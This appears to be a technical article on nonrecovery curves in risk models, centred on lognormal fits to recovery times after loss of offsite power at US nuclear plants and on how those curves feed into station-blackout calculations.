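# Nonrecovery curves and repair transitions in time-dependent risk models

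## How risk models represent recovery over time

A nonrecovery curve gives the probability that a lost function has not been restored by a given time after the failure. Engineers use these curves in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a quantitative analysis of how accidents could happen, how often, and with what consequences. The standard example is a nuclear reactor that loses its connection to the grid. The loss does not damage the reactor immediately. Its emergency generators should start, and if they fail, batteries keep instruments and some cooling running for a few hours. Whether the core overheats depends largely on whether someone restores power before the batteries run out, so a risk model has to include recovery as well as the initial loss of power.

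The same delay between failure and harm occurs in software. A faulty release does damage for as long as it stays in service, and an AI agent that has deleted the wrong files may restore them before anybody needs them. An analyst diagramming such a system would like to include a recovery transition, which is an arrow from "failed" back to "working" with a number beside it. The resulting reduction in estimated risk is called recovery credit.

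### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at each safety function that should respond, such as whether the generators start or whether the backup pump runs. Each path ends in safety or in damage. The analyst calculates a path's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the branch probabilities along the path.

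Many of those branch probabilities come from fault trees, which trace a system failure at the root back to component failures at the leaves. Gates connect the root to the leaves. An AND gate fails when all its inputs fail, an OR gate when any one does, and a voting gate when a set number do. If either of two pumps would be enough, and each fails independently with probability 0.01, an AND gate gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail. A tree with only these gates is called a static fault tree, and it does not represent when a pump failed or how long it stayed down.

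A dynamic fault tree adds gates for order, spares and functional dependence, so that the timing of failures matters. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) describes all three. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in a given order, as when a pump can short-circuit only after it has leaked. A spare gate replaces a failed primary component with a standby. A functional-dependency gate disables a group of components when a trigger fails, as when network devices lose the bus that connects them. Analysts translate the tree into a state-based model, in which each state lists the working and failed components and transitions link the states. To allow repair, they add transitions that return failed components to working order, and a repair box that sets which component a limited crew repairs next.

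These models produce two summary measures. Budde and colleagues define reliability as the probability that the system does not fail before a set mission time, and availability as the long-run proportion of time that it works. Availability can badly mislead anyone who needs to know whether a system will recover in time. For example, one system might run for 1,000 hours between failures and then always be down for exactly 1 hour, while another runs for 100,000 hours and is then down for 100. Both are available 99.9% of the time. If harm follows any outage longer than eight hours, only the second system causes harm, and it does so at every failure.

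### Recovery and repair

Recovery means restoring a lost function by any means, including a substitute for the failed part, while repair means restoring the failed part itself by correcting the cause of its failure. When the motor on a valve fails, an operator who opens the valve with a hand wheel has recovered the function, although the motor is still broken. A mechanic who replaces the motor has repaired it. The distinction comes from the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) standard of two American engineering societies, ASME and ANS, which describes recovery as restoring a function by "overcoming or compensating for" a component's failure. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook that analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to judge how serious a plant event was, adopts the same distinction.

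When grid power is lost, the NRC lists rerouting power around a grid fault as recovery and fixing weather damage as repair. Data on outage durations can therefore mix two quite different processes, since rerouting takes some switching while repair may need crews and spare parts.

The NRC acknowledges that analysts often use "recovery", "repair" and "non-recovery" interchangeably, even though the terms have different definitions. In the handbook, a "recovery event" covers human actions to restore a component or a function, including repair, and the "non-recovery probability" is the probability that this event fails. This probability is a single value for one deadline. When it is derived from data on durations, it is one point on a nonrecovery curve.

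The rules for using such numbers are still changing. ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) expands only two requirements from the 2022 edition, and one of them, HR-H2, covers the conditions for crediting recovery. Almost all the other changes are small editorial corrections.

### The shape of the curve

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that recovery has happened by time $t$ after the failure. The nonrecovery curve is

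$$S(t) = 1 - F(t).$$

A nonrecovery curve starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The NRC explicitly states that estimating the curve from experience requires both the failure time and the recovery time for each event, so a log that records only "restored" can't be used.

In an event tree, the nonrecovery curve supplies branch probabilities. If the batteries last four hours, the branch for "power not back in time" has probability $S(4)$. If the tree models recovery at more than one point, the later branches need conditional probabilities. For example, if power is still out at one hour, the chance that it is still out at four is $S(4)/S(1)$, which is larger than $S(4)$. Using $S(4)$ on the second branch would count the first hour's chance of recovery twice.

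The recovery rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is

$$r(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)},$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability density of the recovery time. In words: of the failures still unresolved at time $t$, it is the fraction per hour that are just about to end. The rate determines the curve, since $S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t r(u)\,du\right)$.

The simplest assumption is a constant rate $r$. The curve is then exponential, $S(t) = e^{-rt}$, with a mean recovery time of $1/r$. Under this assumption, an outage that has lasted ten hours is as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun. A state-based model therefore needs to track only the current state, which is why exponential rates are so common. Budde and colleagues note that numerical methods for dynamic fault trees usually handle only exponential distributions and combinations of them. They use simulation so that failure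 and repair times can follow any continuous distribution.

Real recovery times often look different. Staff clear the easy faults quickly, and what remains is awkward, so the rate drops as an outage drags on. A lognormal distribution can capture this. It assumes that the logarithm of the recovery time follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$S(t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

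with $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. The recovery rate climbs at first and then declines towards zero.

The median of a lognormal is $e^{\mu}$ and the mean is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, so the mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the median. The mean is larger because the distribution is symmetric in ratios. A recovery is as likely to take at least ten times the median as at most a tenth of it, but ten times the median is nine medians above it, while a tenth is only 0.9 below, so the long recoveries raise the mean. With a median of 1 hour and $\sigma = 1.5$, the mean is about 3.1 hours, and 77% of recoveries finish sooner than that.

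Here is that lognormal beside an exponential curve with the same mean:

| Hours since failure | Exponential $S(t)$ | Lognormal $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 0.0004 | 0.017 |

For a deadline of a few hours, the exponential gives a higher probability of nonrecovery than the lognormal. At a full day, it underestimates that probability by a factor of about forty if the lognormal is right. The mean time to recovery alone therefore gives very little information about the risk.

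### Harm before recovery

The time window runs from a failure to the last moment when recovery can still prevent the harm. If the window has a known length $w$, the probability of harm is $S(w)$. Its length usually varies. For example, batteries drain at different speeds, and a corrupted file may go unread for a minute or a month.

Let $g(w)$ be the probability density of the window's length. The probability that the window closes between $w$ and $w + dw$ is $g(w)\,dw$. If it closes then, harm occurs exactly when recovery has not yet happened, which has probability $S(w)$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible lengths gives

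$$P(\text{harm}) = \int_0^\infty g(w)\,S(w)\,dw.$$

This is the central formula for recovery in a risk model. With two constant rates it becomes very simple. Let the window close at rate $d$, the rate of harm, so that $g(w) = d e^{-dw}$, and let recovery come at rate $r$. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \int_0^\infty d\,e^{-(d+r)w}\,dw = \frac{d}{d+r}.$$

In a state-based model, a failed system can move either to harm or back to safety, and the probability of harm is the chance that the transition to harm happens first. If the window for recovery lasts 8 hours on average ($d = 0.125$ per hour) and recovery takes 2 hours on average ($r = 0.5$ per hour), the probability of harm is $d/(d + r) = 0.125/0.625 = 0.2$.

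Now suppose that the window always lasts exactly 8 hours and the recovery rate is the same. The probability of harm is $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, which is eleven times smaller than in the first calculation, even though the average window and the average recovery time are unchanged. Most of the harm in the first calculation comes from windows that happen to be short, and an analyst who replaces a variable window with its average leaves out those cases.

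The same formula applies to redundant equipment. When one of two pumps fails, the window for repairing it lasts until the other one fails, and a repair within that window prevents a system failure. If the surviving pump fails on average once in 1,000 hours and a repair takes 10 hours on average, the probability that the repair comes too late is $d/(d+r) = 0.001/0.101$, or about 1%. Nuclear analysts using outage curves and reliability engineers using repairable fault trees are both calculating the probability that the window closes before recovery.

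The formula assumes that the length of the window and the time to recovery are independent, but often they aren't. A storm that brings down power lines may also block the roads to the plant, and a fault that causes damage quickly may be the hardest to diagnose. When they are dependent, $S(w)$ has to be the nonrecovery curve for failures whose window is $w$, and a curve pooled from all failures will usually be too favourable.

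### Failures whose recovery nobody saw

Records of recovery are rarely complete, because observation, testing or data collection often ends while some systems are still down. For those systems, the recovery time is known only to be longer than the observed downtime, which statisticians call censoring. Leaving out the censored cases, the obvious way to handle them, makes recovery look faster than it is.

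Suppose a team causes ten failures in a test system and watches each for four hours. Six recover, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 hours, and the other four are still down when the team stops watching. The six recovery times average 2 hours, which suggests a recovery rate of 0.5 per hour. An exponential curve with that rate gives a 0.14 chance of still being down at four hours, whereas the observed fraction was 0.4.

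The mistake was to leave out the sixteen hours of downtime observed in the four of the ten tests that ended without recovery. For a constant recovery rate, the standard estimate divides the number of recoveries by all the downtime observed, including downtime in the unfinished tests. This gives $6/(12+16)$, or 0.21 per hour. The correction raises the estimated mean recovery time from 2 hours to 4.7 and the estimated probability of nonrecovery within eight hours from 0.018 to 0.18.

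An analyst can also estimate the curve without assuming a particular shape. At each time when something recovers, the analyst finds the fraction of the cases still under observation that remain down, then multiplies these fractions together. In the example this gives $\frac{8}{10} \times \frac{6}{8} \times \frac{4}{6} = 0.4$ just after three hours, as it should. Cases that leave observation early count in the denominators only until they leave. *Statistical analysis of random duration times*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, gives estimates of the distribution and the cumulative hazard for complete or censored data, along with ways to check whether a chosen model fits. All the usual corrections work only if the reason observation stopped is unrelated to the prospects of recovery. If engineers stop watching a system because it looks hopeless, treating it as an ordinary unfinished case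 again makes recovery look more likely than it is.

No correction can show what the four unfinished cases would have done next. Perhaps they needed five hours. Perhaps no amount of waiting would have helped, because the backup was missing or because nobody had noticed the failure. The fraction of failures of this second kind is the never-recovered share. If $p$ is the share that does recover, and $S_r(t)$ is the nonrecovery curve for that share alone, then

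$$S(t) = (1-p) + p\,S_r(t).$$

The curve falls and levels off at a floor of $1-p$. The ten tests are consistent with a floor anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and only a much longer observation period would narrow that range. If the floor is above zero, the mean recovery time over all failures is infinite, so a published "mean time to recovery" can only describe the failures that ended.

A small floor, the share of failures that never recover, can dominate the risk. In the earlier example, with a fixed eight-hour window and a recovery rate of 0.5 per hour, the probability of harm was 0.018. If 5% of failures never recover, it rises to 0.067. Doubling the recovery rate for the other 95% lowers it only to 0.050, while cutting the never-recovered share from 5% to 1% without changing the recovery rate lowers it to 0.028.

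### What a recovery transition assumes

A single failed state with a constant-rate transition back to safety implies that every failure would eventually recover. Using it sets the never-recovered share to zero, even if no one has checked whether that is true. If some failures cannot recover, the nonrecovery curve has a floor above zero, and the model needs two failed states, one with a transition back to safety and one without, and a probability of entering each.

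NRC normally bases the failure probability of a repair on operating experience from across the industry, and that of a recovery action on human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task under given conditions. Recovery of offsite power is the main exception, because it often lies outside the control of plant staff and there are enough past outages to fit a curve. A software team with a rollback procedure, or a developer whose AI agent sometimes catches its own mistakes, has to find an equivalent basis for estimating recovery. In each case, the analyst has to decide when a model may include a recovery transition and what evidence supports the probability or rate assigned to it.

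## Restoring offsite power at US nuclear plants

The most thoroughly documented nonrecovery curves are for the return of grid power to American reactors. A loss of offsite power (LOOP) cuts grid power to all of a reactor unit's safety buses, the conductors that feed its safety equipment, so all of its emergency generators must start. If the generators fail, the plant is in station blackout. Blackouts account for more than 70% of the estimated risk at some plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005).

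The NRC began a programme on blackout risk in 1980, and in 1988 it required every plant to be able to cool its core through a blackout of a specified length. That year, NUREG-1032 analysed outages from 1968 to 1985 (NUREG is the prefix for the NRC's technical reports), and NUREG/CR-5032 modelled the time to recovery. NUREG/CR-5496 later covered 1980–1996. After a grid blackout in August 2003 cut offsite power to nine reactors, the NRC started a reevaluation, NUREG/CR-6890 (2005), which extended the data to 2004.

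Idaho National Laboratory has updated the analysis ever since. Its web page, *Loss Of Offsite Power*, describes the updates as annual through 2023 and "biannual" after that. The latest edition, Johnson and Ma's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024), includes data through 2023. US plants had no such outages in 2022 or 2023, so those years add nothing to the curves.

### From event reports to durations

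Plant operators describe each outage to the NRC in a licensee event report, from which the laboratory's analysts take the cause and the times. The analysts leave out partial losses, in which at least one safety bus keeps its grid power, and cases in which a running reactor loses offsite power but does not shut down.

The analysts then put each outage in one of four categories. A plant-centered event starts inside the plant, up to the high-voltage terminals of its main transformers. A switchyard-centered event starts between those terminals and the point where the transmission lines leave the site. A grid-related event starts further out, beyond the control of plant staff. A weather-related event comes from widespread severe weather, such as a hurricane or an ice storm. These labels can be misleading, because most lightning outages count as plant or switchyard events, since lightning usually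 strikes a single unit. The earthquake that cut power to both units at North Anna in August 2011 also counts as a switchyard event.

Analysts must also choose how to define the end of an outage. The actual bus restoration time runs until staff reconnect a safety bus to the grid. The potential bus recovery time runs until they could have done so, and it is never longer than the actual time. Johnson and Ma fit their curves to potential times, presumably because staff would hurry to reconnect in a blackout but have no need to when their generators are running.

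Actual and potential recovery times can differ greatly. After a tornado in April 2011, the three units at Browns Ferry took 7,414 minutes, just over five days, to return to grid power, but their potential recovery time is 16 minutes. That figure is an estimate. It appears throughout the event list, always with a switchyard restoration time of one minute, which suggests that analysts often add a standard 15 minutes for switching. Nine of the 85 recovery times used for the current curves are exactly 16 minutes.

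These judgements also change between editions. Johnson and Ma's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2019), which includes data to 2018, gives the potential time for Browns Ferry as the full 7,414 minutes. The later figure may be so short because a 161-kilovolt line had remained available to one of the units. The potential time for a 2009 outage at Braidwood went from 3,098 minutes to 2.

For weather events, the choice between potential and actual restoration times matters more than any statistical issue. The published curve, which uses potential times, gives a median recovery time of 6.2 hours and a 0.45 probability that power is still out at eight hours. Fitting the same kind of curve to the actual times for the same 20 outages raises the median to 21 hours and the probability to 0.82. Neither set of times is quite right for a blackout model, because the actual times include delays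 that nobody would tolerate in a blackout, and the potential times depend on staff succeeding at a task they often did not attempt until much later.

When one incident cuts power to several units at a site, Johnson and Ma count it once and use the longest of the units' recovery times. At Calvert Cliffs in April 2015, for example, one unit could have had power back after 29 minutes and the other after 210, so they record the event as 210 minutes. This avoids treating recovery times from the same incident as independent evidence.

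### Fitting the curves

Johnson and Ma fit a lognormal curve to each category by taking the natural logarithm of every recovery time in hours. The mean of these logarithms is $\mu$ and their sample standard deviation is $\sigma$. All 85 outages ended and have a recorded time, so there is no censoring. Choosing a lognormal also assumes that the never-recovered share is zero, because the curve eventually falls to zero.

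With $n$ outages in a category, the standard errors of the two parameters are

$$\text{SE}(\mu) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\sigma) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}.$$

(The published standard errors of $\sigma$ are slightly smaller than this formula gives and match $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$ instead. The difference is negligible.)

These are the fits to outages from 1997 to 2023, for running and shut-down reactors together:

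| | Plant | Switchyard | Grid | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | 16 | 32 | 17 | 20 |
| $\mu$ (standard error) | 0.53 (0.55) | 0.33 (0.30) | 0.35 (0.33) | 1.83 (0.44) |
| $\sigma$ (standard error) | 2.19 (0.39) | 1.69 (0.21) | 1.36 (0.23) | 1.99 (0.31) |
| Median, hours | 1.69 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 6.20 |
| Mean, hours | 18.61 | 5.78 | 3.57 | 44.49 |
| Nonrecovery at 1 hour | 0.595 | 0.576 | 0.601 | 0.821 |
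| Nonrecovery at 4 hours | 0.347 | 0.265 | 0.223 | 0.587 |
| Nonrecovery at 8 hours | 0.239 | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.449 |
| Nonrecovery at 24 hours | 0.113 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.248 |

Any of the probabilities follows from the two parameters. For a switchyard event at eight hours, $\ln 8 = 2.079$, so

$$S(8) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2.079 - 0.33}{1.69}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.035) = 0.150.$$

The plant, switchyard and grid curves are almost the same at one hour, but at 24 hours a plant-centered outage is six times as likely as a grid-related one to still be going on. Their medians are all close to an hour and a half, so nearly all of this difference comes from $\sigma$.

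The table's values also give the conditional probabilities used in an event tree. If power has been out for four hours, the probability that the outage lasts more than eight hours in total is 0.101/0.223 = 0.45 for a grid event and 0.449/0.587 = 0.76 for a weather event.

In a risk model, each outage category has its own frequency and curve. Johnson and Ma estimate that a running reactor has 0.0074 weather-related outages per year of operation, 0.0070 switchyard-centered, 0.0055 grid-related and 0.0048 plant-centered. Multiplying each frequency by the probability that an outage in that category lasts longer than eight hours, then adding the results, gives about 0.006 per year, or one such outage in roughly 165 years of operation. On these figures, weather causes 30% of all outages and 55% of those longer than eight hours.

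The standard errors are large, and they affect the mean far more than the nonrecovery probabilities. For plant-centered events, lowering $\sigma$ by one standard error gives a mean of 8.6 hours, and raising it by one gives 47 hours, because the mean depends on the exponential of $\sigma^2/2$. The same changes give eight-hour nonrecovery probabilities of 0.19 and 0.27.

### Checking the curves against the outages

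Johnson and Ma list the time for every outage, so it is easy to compare the curves with a plain count of how many outages lasted longer than eight hours:

| Category | Observed | Share | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.239 |
| Switchyard | 7 of 32 | 0.22 | 0.150 |
| Grid | 1 of 17 | 0.06 | 0.101 |
| Weather | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.449 |

The plant-centered curve fits well at 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours. The weather curve looks too optimistic, probably because of three very short potential times of 2, 16 and 16 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, 2 minutes is as far below the median as 48 days is above it, so these entries lower $\mu$ and raise $\sigma$, which makes the curve fall too early. Changing only the Browns Ferry entry back to 7,414 minutes would raise the eight-hour value from 0.45 to 0.51. Still, with only 20 outages, a gap between 0.45 and 0.60 could easily be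 due to chance.

Johnson and Ma's choice of period is a more serious problem. They use 2009–2023 for most of the report because recent years best represent the industry. The recovery times from those years did not fit a lognormal distribution, so they extended the data back to 1997, which gave an acceptable fit. They say they aimed to find the largest set of outages that ended in the latest year and had a lognormal distribution.

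Choosing data to fit the distribution reverses the usual practice. An analyst could have kept the 2009–2023 outages and used either a more flexible curve or the step-by-step estimate, which assumes no shape. But with 36 outages spread over four categories, either would have been very uncertain. The poor fit may be partly due to the coding, since the recent data include three potential recovery times of 2 minutes among many longer than eight hours. One of the three is for the Braidwood outage that was listed at 3,098 minutes in the earlier edition.

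### Lengthening outages

Recovery times seem to be getting longer, which would make an older start date a problem. For all categories together, Johnson and Ma find an upward trend from 1997 to 2023 with a p-value of 0.018, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real trend. Their fitted line rises from about 1 hour in 1997 to 6.4 hours in 2023. If the trend is real, a curve pooled over the whole period would underestimate recovery times for an outage today.

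The trend is much less clear for running reactors, where a fast accident is most likely. Among the 47 outages at running reactors, the trend line rises only from 1.0 to 2.6 hours (p = 0.375). Among the 38 at shut-down reactors, it rises from 1 to 31 hours (p = 0.003). Perhaps staff at a shut-down plant, whose fuel gives off less heat, are more willing to finish repairs before restoring power. Using potential times should remove that effect, but only as far as analysts can tell what staff could have done. The published curves combine both groups, so a model of a running reactor that uses them includes some of the longer times from shutdown.

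The evidence for the trend has also weakened. In the 2018 edition, Johnson and Ma found a significant rise for all outages (p ≈ 0.00001) and for grid-related ones (p = 0.012). In the 2023 edition, the grid-related trend was no longer significant (p = 0.591). No new grid-related outages had happened in between, so the difference must come from changes in how analysts classified and timed the old ones.

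The mean for plant-centered events, by contrast, rose from 4.53 hours in the 2018 edition to 18.61 hours in the 2023 edition. The main change is the start date of the data. The 2018 edition used 33 plant-centered events going back to 1988, and the 2023 edition uses 16 going back to 1997. Only one new plant-centered outage occurred in those five years, with a potential recovery time of 62 minutes, so the higher mean does not show that recovery became slower.

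The older outages were much shorter. None of the 21 plant-centered outages from 1988 to 1996 with a known duration lasted five hours, but six of the 16 since then did. The change came around 1997 or later, and the short early outages had obscured it. Johnson and Ma give this as their reason for dropping the older data.

A single event also has a large effect on the fitted curve. In March 2013, Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One lost offsite power for six days after a human error during a shutdown. Those 144 hours are two-thirds of all the plant-centered outage time since 1997. Leaving this event out lowers the fitted mean from 18.6 hours to 7.7 and the eight-hour nonrecovery probability from 0.24 to 0.17. The event belongs in the data because it is exactly the sort of outage that a risk model should account for, but the difference shows how much a curve fitted to 16 outages depends on whether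 the period includes one very long one.

### The choice of distribution

The lognormal is a conventional choice, and other curves may fit a small set of recovery times about as well. Kelly (2010), in *Impact of Uncertainty on Calculations for Recovery from Loss of Offsite Power*, tested how much the choice of curve matters, using 14 grid-related outages from one US region. The outages lasted between 6 minutes and about six and a half hours. Kelly fitted exponential, lognormal and Weibull distributions to the data and used each to calculate the probability that power is still out at eight hours. The Weibull generalises the exponential by allowing the recovery rate to rise or fall with time.

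Kelly calculated each probability in two ways. The simpler way is to put the best-fitting parameters into the formula. For the exponential, the best-fitting rate is 14 recoveries divided by 15.3 hours of total outage, or 0.91 per hour, which gives $e^{-7.3}$, about 0.0007. But 14 outages are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Kelly's 90% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.35 per hour, and at 0.55 the probability is $e^{-4.4}$, or 0.012. The second way is to average the probability over the plausible rates. Slow rates raise the average much more than fast rates lower it, so the result is four times larger.

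| Distribution | Best-fitting parameters | Averaged over uncertainty | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.0007 | 0.0028 | 0.00002 to 0.012 |
| Weibull | 0.0028 | 0.012 | 0.00006 to 0.052 |
| Lognormal | 0.0088 | 0.023 | 0.0009 to 0.078 |

The largest central estimate is more than 30 times the smallest, though all of them come from the same 14 outages. None of those outages lasted eight hours, so every number in the table is an extrapolation that depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail.

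The data favour the lognormal but don't settle which shape is right. Kelly checked whether each fitted model would plausibly produce an outage as long as the longest one observed, which lasted 6.5 hours. Under the exponential, 97.5% of outages should end within about 4.7 hours, under the Weibull within about 6, and under the lognormal within about 7.5, so the longest outage is hard to explain under the first two. The lognormal also had the best score on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, but its lead was small. On one of them, the Bayesian information criterion, it scored 33.3 against 34.2 for the exponential (lower is better), which corresponds to weights of about 56% for the lognormal, 36% for the exponential and 9% for the Weibull. Averaging the three models with such weights, Kelly got a nonrecovery probability of 0.015.

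The disagreement shrinks when the deadline falls within the range of the data. Kelly also used the three curves in a calculation where a generator fails within the first 24 hours and staff then have a little over an hour to restore power. The averaged results ranged only from 0.0004 to 0.0006.

This supports the laboratory's choice of the lognormal over the exponential, at least for grid events. But the laboratory calculated its published nonrecovery probabilities from the best-fitting parameters alone. Averaging over the uncertainty in $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would raise the 24-hour value for grid events from 0.019 to about 0.03. The laboratory publishes the standard errors an analyst would need to do this.

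### Units and sites that lose power together

Many outages affect more than one reactor. Of the 43 unit-level losses of offsite power between 2009 and 2023, 13 came from just six incidents, five of which affected two units and one of which affected three. Johnson and Ma estimate the probability that all the units at a multi-unit site lose offsite power, given that at least one does:

| Category | Incidents at multi-unit sites | Affecting all units | Estimated probability |
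|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Switchyard | 10 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Grid | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Weather | 3 | 2 | 0.63 |
| All | 22 | 6 | 0.28 |

Each estimated probability is the number of incidents affecting all units plus 0.5, divided by the total number of incidents plus 1. This standard Bayesian adjustment prevents estimates of exactly 0 or 1 when there are few incidents. For grid events, the 90% interval runs from 0.43 to nearly 1.

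The zero for plant-centered events depends partly on how analysts classified the losses. In April 2012, the second unit at Catawba was down for refuelling and drawing its offsite power through the first unit, so it also lost power when the first unit had a plant-centered outage. The analysts recorded the second unit's loss as switchyard-centered.

Dependence between units affects recovery as well as the initial loss of power. Two units waiting for the same transmission line will get power back at about the same time, so a model that draws a separate recovery time for each will greatly overestimate the probability that at least one recovers early. After a grid event, the probability that a unit is still without power at eight hours is 0.101. If one repair restores two units, the probability that both are still without power is also 0.101, whereas independent recovery times would make it $0.101^2$,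 or about 0.01.

Using one duration per site removes the dependence between units at the same site, but not the dependence between sites. The blackout of August 2003 affected nine units at seven sites, so it supplied seven of the 17 recovery times used for the grid curve. Those seven range from 54 minutes at Ginna to about 11 hours at Davis-Besse, and their geometric mean is 2.6 hours, compared with 0.9 hours for the other ten. The standard error formulas treat all 17 times as independent, but the effective number of grid failures is closer to 11, so the standard errors understate the curve's uncertainty.

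### Outages unlike those in the US record

The longest recovery time in the data behind the current curves is six days, at Arkansas Nuclear One. The second longest is 83 hours, at Waterford during a hurricane in August 2005. Three outages abroad help show how far the curves can be extended.

In April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, according to POWER Magazine's *Full Coverage*. Spain's running reactors shut down and relied on their emergency generators, and the plants had grid power again within a day. This is the foreign case closest to the US data, because the 2003 blackout was also a rapid, wide-area collapse. The US grid curve gives a 0.02 probability of an outage longer than 24 hours. Spain's recovery is compatible with that, but one more grid failure is hardly a test of the curve. Restoration after a total collapse depends on which power stations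 can start without outside power, how much neighbouring countries can supply and how early the grid operator reconnects nuclear sites. US outage durations can't show how Spain compares on any of these factors.

Fukushima Daiichi lost its grid connection in the March 2011 earthquake and went without offsite power for more than a week. To estimate the probability of such a long outage from the US curves, an analyst would first have to choose a category. The switchyard curve gives a probability of 0.002 for an outage longer than a week, while the weather curve, which includes widespread destruction, gives 0.05. The only earthquake in the US list, at North Anna, is classed as a switchyard event and had a potential recovery time of about nine hours, but one earthquake is not enough to decide which curve to use.

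The US recovery times end when power reaches, or could reach, a working safety bus. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the emergency generators and much of the switchgear that distributes power inside the plant, so a live transmission line at the site boundary would not have been enough. The same event caused the outage, disabled the backup and slowed the recovery, which violates the assumption that the time window and the recovery time are independent.

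The third case is Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, which went without offsite power for about a month in autumn 2025. Its six reactors were already shut down, so they needed far less cooling than running ones. War damage to transmission lines caused the outage, and the location of the damage would make it a grid-related event. On the US grid curve, the probability of an outage lasting 30 days is about 2 in a million. On the weather curve it is 0.0085, roughly 4,000 times as high. Both numbers are extrapolations from fitted formulas, since no US outage has lasted even a quarter as long. Recovery at Zaporizhzhia depended on when crews could safely reach the lines in a war zone, which the US data don't measure. The laboratory's coding scheme has a category for sabotage, but none of the listed outages falls under it.

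The US curves can supply a baseline for ordinary failures in a grid that repair crews can reach. To cover other failures, an analyst would need to add a separate initiating event with its own frequency and curve, or at least to assume that some share of outages outlasts any realistic time window. If 1% of grid-related outages lasted that long, the 24-hour nonrecovery probability would rise from 0.019 to 0.029. Observing no such outage among 17 is quite compatible with a share of 1%, or even 10%.

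## Combining power recovery with generator failure in a station blackout

A station blackout begins when a plant's last emergency generator fails during a loss of offsite power. It leads to core damage if the cooling that works without alternating-current (AC) power stops before AC power returns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approximates the risk of this sequence as the product of the frequency of outages, the probability that the emergency power system fails, and the probability that the equipment for coping with a blackout fails.

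Simply multiplying the probability of generator failure by the probability that power is not recovered ignores timing. If the last generator runs for 15 hours before it fails, the grid operator has already had 15 hours to restore power, and the outage may well be over.

### What sets the time window

A blackout leaves a plant with batteries and with pumps that run on steam from the reactor's leftover heat. In *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues define a standard blackout at a pressurised-water reactor so that researchers can compare simulation methods on the same accident. A steam-driven pump should start one minute after the power fails, but it may not start, or may stop later. The batteries, which supply the control-room instruments and some of the valves, run down after 2 to 8 hours. The seals on the main coolant pumps leak from the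 start. The accident counts as damage once the fuel's metal cladding exceeds a set temperature.

In a boiling-water reactor, steam-driven pumps can inject water into the reactor for a limited time. *Loss of Offsite Power Modeling* (Buell 2015) lists the limits from one plant's risk assessment. One pump reaches its exhaust pressure limit after about 10 hours and the temperature limit for the water it draws after about 11. Another reaches its water temperature limit after 8 hours. The NRC's plant models credit these pumps for at most 12 hours. Operators can extend the pumps' operating time by disconnecting less important loads from the batteries, refilling the water tank, or continuing to control a pump after the batteries run out.

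It is less clear whether power that returns after the batteries are flat counts as recovery. Buell reports that NRC models typically don't allow it and calls this a key uncertainty. O'Leary and colleagues assume instead that returning AC power also restores the equipment that depended on the batteries. If the batteries last four hours and the core would survive for six, the probability that power comes back too late under the NRC's usual assumption is 0.22 for a grid-related outage and 0.59 for a weather-related one. Under the other assumption, it is 0.14 and 0.51.

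### Hourly nonrecovery events

The NRC's plant models contain a separate nonrecovery event for each whole hour from 0 to 24. Each event's probability comes from the fitted curve for offsite power, and a second set of events covers the repair of a diesel generator. All the plant models use the same industry-average curves. If a branch of the event tree has a four-hour time window, the model uses the four-hour event.

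The software then lists the cut sets, which are minimal combinations of events that lead to damage. One cut set might contain the loss of the grid, the failure of one generator to start, the failure of a second while running, and the failure to restore offsite power within four hours. Its frequency is the frequency of grid loss multiplied by the probabilities of the other events, as for a path through an event tree.

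Buell uses a 24-hour mission time for running failures, so the model counts generator failures only in the first 24 hours after the grid fails. The probability of failure is 0.0038 in the first hour and 0.001 in each later hour, which adds up to 0.027 over the day.

### Treating a late failure as an immediate one

A generator that doesn't start has failed at time zero, so the four-hour window starts when the grid is lost. For a generator that fails at hour $t$, damage comes at hour $t+4$, and the relevant probability is $S(t+4)$. The static model still uses $S(4)$, which overstates the risk because $S(t+4)$ is never larger than $S(4)$.

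To see by how much, suppose that a plant has one working generator when it loses the grid. The generator fails at a small constant rate $\lambda$ over 24 hours, nobody repairs it, and damage follows four hours after it fails unless grid power is back. The static model multiplies the probability of a generator failure by the four-hour nonrecovery probability:

$$P_{\text{static}} = \left(1-e^{-24\lambda}\right)S(4) \approx 24\lambda\,S(4).$$

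The more exact calculation considers each possible failure time. The generator fails between $t$ and $t+dt$ with probability of about $\lambda\,dt$, and damage follows with probability $S(t+4)$, so

$$P \approx \lambda\int_0^{24} S(t+4)\,dt.$$

This kind of integral, which combines the distribution of one event's time with the curve for another, is a convolution. Dividing the second result by the first gives

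$$C = \frac{\frac{1}{24}\int_0^{24} S(t+4)\,dt}{S(4)}.$$

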